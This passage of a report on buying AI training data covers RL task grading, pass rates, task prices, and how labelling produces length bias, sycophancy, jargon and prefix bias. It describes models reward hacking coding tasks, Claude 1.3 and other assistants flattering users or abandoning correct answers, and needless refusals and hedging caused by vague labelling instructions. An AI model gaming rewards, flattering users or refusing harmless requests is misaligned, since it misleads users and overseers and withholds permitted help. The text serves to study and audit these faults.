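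These rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection, so the result doesn't prove that paid experts would make the same mistake. But in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76 per cent of the weight also goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and models rather than people judged the final answers. Scale AI, which sells expert data and training environments, also has a commercial interest in both papers, since the first supports buying rubrics and the second supports paying for better ones.

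A buyer can check for reward hacking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 training steps with both the usual judge and a stronger one from another model family. If the usual judge's scores keep rising and the stronger judge's don't, the buyer should stop and read some answers. The buyer can also combine a rubric with a program, as in the earlier invoice task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which this combination did better than either reward alone.

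### Deciding whether a task is usable

Buyers of reinforcement-learning tasks use different acceptance tests from buyers of comparisons. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment start-ups and at large and small AI laboratories about such tasks, nine in conversation and nine in writing. The research organisation Epoch AI published their newsletter post in early 2026.

Interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the main requirement for reinforcement-learning tasks. As one put it, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". A model may hack a coding task by looking up the official fix in a later version of the files or online. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

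Hard tasks need especially accurate graders. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 per cent of attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 2 per cent of the failures. In 10,000 attempts, the grader would reward 200 successes and 196 failures, so almost half of the rewards would go to failures. If the model succeeded half the time, only about 2 per cent of the same grader's rewards would go to failures.

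A blind solve tests whether the task is possible by having another expert attempt it with the same prompt and files as the model, but without the author's solution or rubric. If this expert fails, the author may have left out a necessary fact. If they succeed by a different method and the grader rejects their work, the grader is too strict. An expert who has read the solution can easily miss either problem.

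The task must also have a suitable pass rate, the share of attempts in which the current model succeeds. Common training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average reward for attempts at the same task. If one attempt out of 64 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is about 0.016, and training reinforces the successful attempt because its reward is about 0.984 above the average. If all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

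With a pass rate of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is:

1 - 0.98^64 = 0.73

In the other 27 per cent of cases, the laboratory pays for 64 attempts and gets no useful signal. More attempts help:

| Pass rate | At least one success in 16 | In 64 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | Over 99% |

Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These rules can give different results, since a buyer who requires one success in 64 attempts will reject more than a quarter of tasks whose true pass rate is 2 per cent and accept almost half of those at 1 per cent. A successful blind solve is a reason to keep a task that the model has never solved, because it shows that the task is possible. The contract should name the model and the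 number of attempts, because a task may be too hard for one model and too easy for its successor.

One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent. As the model improves, it may begin to solve some of the tasks that started at 0. Once a task's pass rate reaches about 70 per cent, the laboratory might drop it. The task would still produce plenty of successes and failures to compare, but the model may learn more from the same amount of computing on a harder task.

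Pass rates mainly apply to graders that return 0 or 1. With a rubric, 64 poor answers can receive 64 different scores, so the model can learn from them even if none is good enough to use. The buyer should check that an expert would rank those answers in roughly the same order, because otherwise the model may learn from the grader's mistakes.

### What tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviews are also a rare public source of prices.

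| Purchase | Reported price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 | Several interviewees |
| Unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 | Interviewees, who called it rare |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Contract | $300,000–$500,000 | One researcher |
| Contract for a quarter | $1 million or more, often | One founder |
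| Exclusive use | Four to five times the shared price | Two founders |

Eighteen interviewees are too few to establish a market average, and some prices come from only one or two of them. Barber and Denain don't name the interviewees or say how they chose them, and founders who sell environments have a reason to quote high prices. The tenfold price range for a single task is wide enough to cover very different products, and it doesn't separate exclusive tasks from shared ones, although exclusivity alone could account for half of the difference.

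At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract buys 400 tasks, whereas $500,000 bought 30,000 comparisons in the earlier preference-data example. The checks help to explain the difference. Suppose one expert spends six hours writing a task, another spends three hours on the blind solve, and a reviewer spends two hours reading attempts and testing the grader. At $80 an hour each, their pay comes to $880. If pay makes up 65 per cent of the bill, the vendor charges about $1,350. If it charges only for accepted tasks and three in ten fail the checks, it has to charge about $1,930 for each accepted task. At $200 a task, the same vendor could pay for just over an hour and a half of work in total.

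Interviewees said that quality control was the main limit on growth. One founder said that finding experts wasn't very hard but managing them and checking their work was. A researcher worried about how to ensure that contractors weren't using language models. Another complained that many vendors used AI to produce buggy copies of websites, which were useless for training.

The price of a website copy covers only the software, which can support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500 per task if the buyer orders 200 tasks, or $300 if the buyer orders 1,000.

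Exclusive rights to a task may cost four to five times as much as shared access because the vendor could otherwise sell the task to about that many laboratories. Only a handful of laboratories spend heavily on such data. A buyer gains most from exclusivity when the task would reveal its plans or when the skill would distinguish its model from its rivals'. Buyers can save money by sharing tasks that teach common office skills. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises ready-made tasks and environments that buyers can license within weeks and extend with their own tasks.

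Later reports give more information about demand than about prices. Halluminate, a nine-person firm that builds financial environments, claims annualised revenue of more than $50 million, according to Inc. Russia. In one of its test tasks, a model must amend a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings, while the deal's terms keep changing. Its chief executive estimates that environments must become twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful to the best models. He sells such environments, but if he is right, a fixed price per task would cover less and less of the work needed to make a useful one.

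### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that laboratories should pay much more per task because training on each one is expensive. They work at Mechanize, which sells software-engineering tasks, and the post ends with a job advertisement.

Their calculation starts with the length of an attempt. In August 2025 they put it at about 100,000 tokens for the most advanced tasks and expected it to reach 500,000 within a year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

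500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

If a laboratory uses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on computing. Erdil and colleagues think it would make little sense to spend only $100 on the task itself. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would favour quality over quantity and probably pay "a few thousand dollars per task" when training their flagship models.

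The list price of tokens is probably higher than a laboratory's real cost. It includes the seller's profit, so a laboratory that trains on its own or rented chips pays less. Erdil and colleagues reply that the laboratory could have sold that computing power to customers, but this holds only if there is enough demand for all of it. If the real cost is a third of the list price, the total falls to $800. Much of a long attempt may also be files and test results that the model reads, and sellers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes.

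The figure of five uses per task may also be too high. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg argues that an environment loses nearly all its value once models have learned the skill it teaches, but Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as a one-time purchase that laboratories reuse for later models. They can both be right if the copies stay useful longer than the tasks. A laboratory that drops a task after two runs spends $960 on computing at Mechanize's prices, and can then order harder tasks for the same copy.

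The argument is still right that the more a laboratory spends on training with each task, the less the purchase price matters to the total cost. The table shows how much more a model must learn from a $2,000 task than from a $200 task for the two to be equally good value.

| Computing cost over the task's life | Total for a $200 task | Total for a $2,000 task | How much more it must teach |
|---|---|---|---|
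| None | $200 | $2,000 | 10 times as much |
| $480 (100,000 tokens per attempt) | $680 | $2,480 | 3.6 times |
| $800 (a third of Mechanize's estimate) | $1,000 | $2,800 | 2.8 times |
| $2,400 (Mechanize's estimate) | $2,600 | $4,400 | 1.7 times |

Even at Mechanize's estimate, the more expensive task has to be much better to be worth buying, and a high price doesn't guarantee that, since a buyer who pays four times as much for exclusivity gets the same task. Erdil and colleagues report no experiment comparing models trained on cheap and expensive tasks with the same total budget. A laboratory could run one by buying a small batch of each and measuring the improvement per dollar, including compute costs.

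The evidence on their forecast is mixed. The price range of $200 to $2,000 per task in early 2026 was below the forecast of "a few thousand dollars", although some complex tasks cost far more. Those prices date from only about five months after the forecast and may have risen since. Laboratories have moved towards expert work and more elaborate environments, as Erdil and colleagues expected, but cheap, automatically produced tasks have not disappeared. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. At $2,000 each, they would have cost about $49 million.

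Total spending on environments hadn't come close to spending on computing either. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The two figures concern different companies, and the second covers much more than reinforcement learning. Testing the forecast properly would require the prices laboratories paid for accepted tasks in August 2026 or later, separated by type of task and by whether the sale was exclusive.

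## How labelling choices show up in model behaviour

A developer learns what it has actually rewarded only by examining the trained model, whether it buys comparisons, rubrics or tasks. For example, if a user asks how long to boil an egg and the assistant replies with 300 words on pan sizes, altitude and food safety, the padding could have come from the labelling instructions, the labels, the reward model or the optimisation.

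| Where the padding started | What the developer would find | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The document asks for thorough answers, and labellers obeyed it | A new rule and new labels |
| Labellers' habits | The document doesn't mention length, and labellers lean towards longer answers | A rule about length, or pairs in which length doesn't predict the winner |
| Amplification | Labellers hardly care about length, but the reward model or the trained model strongly favours it | Changes to the reward model's training or to the optimiser |

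Some cases fit more than one row. For example, the case of OpenAI's 2019 labellers, who had no rule against copied summaries, could go in either of the first two rows.

### How a slight preference for length grows

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed length through most of this chain. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. Only one set, WebGPT, contained human labellers' choices between long answers to questions. The second used votes on Stack Exchange, and the third consisted of pairs in which a language model had written one response to be better and the other to be worse.

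WebGPT's labellers chose the longer answer in 55.7 per cent of pairs. Scores from the reward model trained on their choices were much more closely tied to length, with a correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The average answer grew from 100 tokens before RLHF to 230 after it.

Optimisation can enlarge a preference even if the reward model learns it exactly. A reward model that gave the longer answer a 55.7 per cent chance would score it about 0.23 higher. Training then maximises the score minus a penalty, weighted by a number λ, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to give a short or a long answer, the best result under this objective is:

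odds of the long answer = e^(score difference / λ)

| λ | Odds of the long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 to 1 | 55.7% |
| 0.12 | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |
| 0.04 | About 300 to 1 | 99.7% |

Singhal and colleagues normally set λ to 0.04 and tried 0.12 as a stronger restraint. The table gives the theoretical end point of training for two answers that differ only in length, and a real run may stop well short of it. But it shows why a model can almost always do something that labellers preferred only slightly more than half the time.

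The reward model had also exaggerated the preference for longer answers before optimisation began. It learned very little from most training pairs and gave both answers similar scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even if the labeller had chosen the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a few easy, length-biased pairs may have had a disproportionate effect on training.

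To separate length from other improvements, the study compared answers of similar length from before and after RLHF. On WebGPT, only about 2 per cent of the increase in reward remained. That figure is uncertain because the answers from before and after hardly overlapped in length. When training restrained the model more strongly, which kept its answers shorter, the figure was still only 15 per cent. On Stack Exchange questions, more than half of the increase remained.

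They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a target length and fell as an answer became shorter or longer. The last two columns show how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

| Comparisons | Longer answer preferred | Standard reward | Length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labellers) | 55.7% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (votes) | 59.6% | 58% | 59% |
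| Model-written pairs | 63.1% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on answer length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Language models imitating human judges picked the winners, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves favour length. That bias can't fully explain the result, though. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the standard model's. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a higher average of 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the length-only model learned to add description instead.

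A buyer can balance the data by removing pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the model's answers became shorter than the starting model's and beat the standard RLHF model's 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on balanced pairs predicted labellers' choices only 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Without length as a cue, it had learned almost nothing from the human labels. For the model-written pairs, balancing barely reduced the correlation with length.

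### Agreeing with the user

Lambert, in *Preference Data*, considers length and formatting problems easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. A program can count words, but it can't easily check whether a model is right to agree with a user.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

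To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons Anthropic had collected under its loose 2022 instructions. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that the labeller would choose an answer, with the others held constant. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices that had not been used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

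No single feature changed the chance that labellers preferred a response by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The preference for agreement is therefore about as slight as the preference for length in WebGPT, and optimisation could enlarge it in the same way. But labellers also favoured truthful answers, and a reward model that has learned both preferences rewards truth too, so the result is harder to predict when agreement and truth conflict.

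Anthropic's labellers held the conversations themselves, so they judged replies to their own statements. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Giving the two jobs to different people might reduce flattery, but it makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

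Sharma and colleagues also tested people who had no stake in the belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to each, one that corrected the misconception and explained why, and one that argued for it convincingly. The workers couldn't look anything up, but they usually chose the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Those who chose the other reply had been misled by a convincing argument rather than pleased by agreement with their own views. That calls for a different remedy, such as time and tools for checking facts.

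The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false reply above the helpful correction 45 per cent of the time. It scored false replies above short corrections without an explanation 95 per cent of the time, but that figure also reflects a preference for detail. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by using another reward model to pick the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts as each false reply. The Claude 2 reward model had learned from AI judgements of harmlessness as well as human judgements of helpfulness, so its errors do not come only from human labellers.

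During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. When the researchers instead sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one the same reward model scored highest, the model repeated fewer mistakes and went along with users' wrong suggestions less often. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimisation.

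*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and also finds that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A buyer who penalised all agreement would therefore also penalise some correct answers.

### Sycophancy before the comparisons

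Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues investigated this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) by testing three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The table averages their published scores across the three families.

| Behaviour | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After comparisons | Final |
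|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Training on demonstrations brought the largest increase in the last two behaviours and reduced the first. Training on comparisons raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause.

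They emphasise that the models' scores after demonstrations were at least 92 per cent of their scores after comparisons. This ratio can understate the effect of the comparisons. For Tülu 3, the rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 72.1 to 84.8 per cent after demonstrations and to 92.0 per cent after comparisons. The comparisons contributed more than a third of the total increase, even though the score after demonstrations was already 92 per cent of the final score. SmolLM3 had already reached 91.8 per cent after demonstrations, which left little room for a further rise.

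The study also doesn't test paid labellers directly. Much of the preference data behind these open models may reflect other models' judgements. A laboratory that buys comparisons from people could see a larger or smaller effect.

Buyers have reason to check demonstrations for flattery too. Yang and colleagues searched each model's training data for text that activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets were collections of demonstrations, though the researchers caution that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the behaviour. But if a labeller opens every example answer with "Great question!", supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the phrase directly, without any labeller having to prefer it.

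### Lists, jargon and vague claims

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and reward-model preferences on five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

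The reward models' preference for lists mostly reflected human taste rather than amplifying it. The models chose the rewritten answer with a list in 89.5 per cent of test pairs. People chose the lists about as often when little else differed, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 13 per cent of pairs. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one answer used a list, it won 65.5 per cent of the time, probably because differences in content hide part of the preference in ordinary data.

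Jargon and vagueness fit the third row of the opening table better. Answers with jargon won only 54.4 per cent of the training pairs in which the other answer had none. Yet on the test pairs, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about both jargon and vagueness, mostly because they favoured the version with more of it. A buyer who saw a model trained with such a reward model write "hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure might blame the labellers, although most of them would have chosen the plainer answer.

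The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 40 per cent of pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50 per cent. A reward model can therefore match people's overall rate of choosing flattery while having learned little about when they welcome praise.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used three commercial language models as judges. The models chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A developer that replaces human labels with AI feedback to avoid human weaknesses could therefore train a more flattering model.

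The researchers partly corrected the reward model without buying new human labels. They took pairs of answers in which neither had a given flaw, rewrote the rejected answer to add the flaw, and trained the reward model to score the rewritten answer below the chosen one. The model's disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, while its scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. For lists and flattery, disagreement rose slightly because the correction went too far. A buyer should therefore measure what people prefer before training against a feature.

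Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels in the training collection as human, but the collection combines several public datasets, and some of the labels do not record a person's choice. The researchers tested reward models and judges but did not train an assistant, so they did not measure how much of each bias would reach an assistant's answers.

### Sentences placed before an answer

Lambert uses "prefix bias" to mean that the beginning of an answer influences the preference too much. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower version in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* by putting a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man.", before otherwise unchanged answers.

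In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from Reddit's legal advice forum. Given two copies of the same answer, the model scored the copy that began "I am a woman." above the one without a prefix 98.8 per cent of the time. Even a tiny bonus for that sentence could produce this result, so they also added the sentence to the answer that voters had liked less. The model's accuracy fell from 79 to 61 per cent, so the bonus was often large enough to outweigh real differences between answers.

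The bias seems to come mainly from the comparisons. The language models behind the reward models favoured different identities before they were trained on comparisons, but all favoured similar ones after training on Reddit votes. Reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons instead scored answers without a prefix highest, perhaps because a statement of identity looks out of place in a chatbot's reply.

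The labels came from Reddit voters rather than contracted labellers, and nobody asked the voters to choose between answers with and without such statements, so the reward model had to extrapolate from patterns in their votes. More careful labelling of the original pairs might not help, because even correct labels could contain a misleading pattern. Adding random prefixes to both answers during training stopped the prefix from helping to predict the winner, which greatly reduced the effect with little loss of accuracy.

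### Confidence and favourite words

Labellers can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive a model's answers were and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers marked fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than those answers contained. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

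Labellers told to prefer accurate answers may still choose confident false ones, believing they are following the instruction. If a false answer is "The treaty was signed in 1951" and the correct one is "I think it was 1952", a labeller who doesn't check will probably choose the first. Adding a rule that rewards humility can cause the opposite problem. OpenAI suspected that such a rule led InstructGPT to hedge too much. Requiring labellers to check the date addresses the error directly but takes longer.

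The effect of labelling on vocabulary is harder to trace. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". They compared versions of Meta's Llama to find words that preference training might have encouraged, then asked people to choose between texts with and without such words. The participants systematically preferred the texts that contained them. A small preference like this could grow as the preference for length does.

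A popular theory is that "delve" reflects the regional English of labellers in African countries. The participants' choices make it plausible that labellers had a role, but don't show that regional English was the cause. To test that, a researcher could give labellers from several regions the same pairs of texts, differing only in that word. If labellers in Nigeria, India and the United States all favoured "delve" equally, the theory would be much less plausible. If only one group did, the researcher would still need to know how many of the developer's labels came from that group. Few outsiders could find out, because developers rarely publish where their labellers live.

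### Refusals and hedging

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that underspecified instructions for labellers can cause unwanted behaviour. The model may give dangerous advice in response to unsafe requests, or refuse harmless requests and hedge too much.

Vague instructions can produce both faults at once. Suppose a document tells labellers to prefer "safe" answers but doesn't explain how to treat a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Some labellers will choose a refusal, and others will choose a list of warnings. A reward model trained on these choices may learn that any question about poison calls for a refusal. A user who asks whether their cleaning products are safe together would then get no answer.

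In later work on rule-based rewards, OpenAI researchers traced needless refusals to a gap in their instructions, added the missing examples and trained again. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the general statement about GPT-4.

### Values and opinions

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the values in three public datasets. Five researchers read 6,501 examples from Anthropic's preference data and assigned each a main value. Almost 37 per cent concerned a practical search for information and 31 per cent a wish for knowledge. Only 3 per cent concerned justice or the rights of people and animals. The researchers then trained a small language model to classify the rest.

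These shares describe what people talked about more than what labellers preferred. A reward model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the classifier found almost no difference between them. It assigned "knowledge" to 33.84 per cent of chosen texts and 33.71 per cent of rejected ones, and "justice" to 1.76 per cent of both.

Part of the reason may be that the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each text. The chosen and rejected texts in Anthropic's data begin with the same conversation and usually differ only in the last reply, so in longer conversations the classifier may never have processed the part that differed. An audit of labellers' values would have to compare the two final replies directly.

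When the researchers read the examples, they found chosen answers that were plainly unethical, including one that went along with a request to make society worse for women. The labeller may have picked the less bad of two bad answers, but if the developer also uses chosen answers as demonstrations, the model will learn to imitate them.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to questions from American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. Models tuned with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, whereas pretrained models were closer to other groups. The models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people.

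The shift after tuning suggests that post-training passes on people's opinions, but doesn't show whose. Labellers may have preferred answers that matched their own politics, or the developer's instructions may have favoured a cautious tone that resembles one side's views. The demonstrations may also have come from a narrow group of writers. A developer could isolate the labellers' influence by having people with different politics judge the same answers under the same instructions. If their choices hardly differ, recruiting a more representative workforce will change the model very little, and the developer should look at its instructions and prompts.

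### The unchecked link from specification to behaviour

In his lecture on preference data, Lambert calls the path from specification to data to behaviour an "unaudited gap". To audit it, a developer could take 500 questions with two accurate answers each, one concise and one padded, and record how often each participant in the chain favours the padded one.

| Who or what favours padding | Share | Can outsiders check? |
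|---|---|---|
| Research team applying the specification | 10% | Roughly, if the specification is public |
| Labellers | 15% | No |
| Reward model | 60% | No |
| Trained model, in its own answers | 85% | Yes |

The largest increase occurs between the labellers and the reward model, so rewriting the instructions would help little. An outsider, who sees only the 10 and 85 per cent figures, could easily conclude that the labellers had ignored the specification.

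Users need a published specification to tell whether a behaviour, such as a refusal, is a mistake or the developer's policy. An evaluation can then measure how often the model departs from that policy, but neither the specification nor the evaluation identifies the cause. A good result doesn't show that labellers followed the specification, because the developer may have corrected their bias later with different data. The evaluation can also have the same bias as the model, for example if a judge that favours flattering answers is used to test for flattery.

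Yang and colleagues could go further because the developers of their three model families released intermediate versions and most of the training data. For a model trained on purchased labels, an auditor would also need the version of the instructions that labellers used, a sample of their individual choices and access to the reward model. A laboratory that considers these too sensitive to publish could share them with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

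Even then, the auditor would be looking for causes after the event. An experiment would provide stronger evidence, but none of the studies in this section gave groups of labellers different instructions for the same answers and then trained a model on each group's choices. A laboratory could do this with 5,000 pairs of answers. One group would follow the existing instructions, a second would follow the revised ones, and a third would also follow the existing ones, to show how much models differ when only the labellers change. At the earlier price of $16.67 per comparison, the three sets of labels would cost about $250,000. The laboratory should train several models on each set, because two training runs on identical data can also produce different behaviour.
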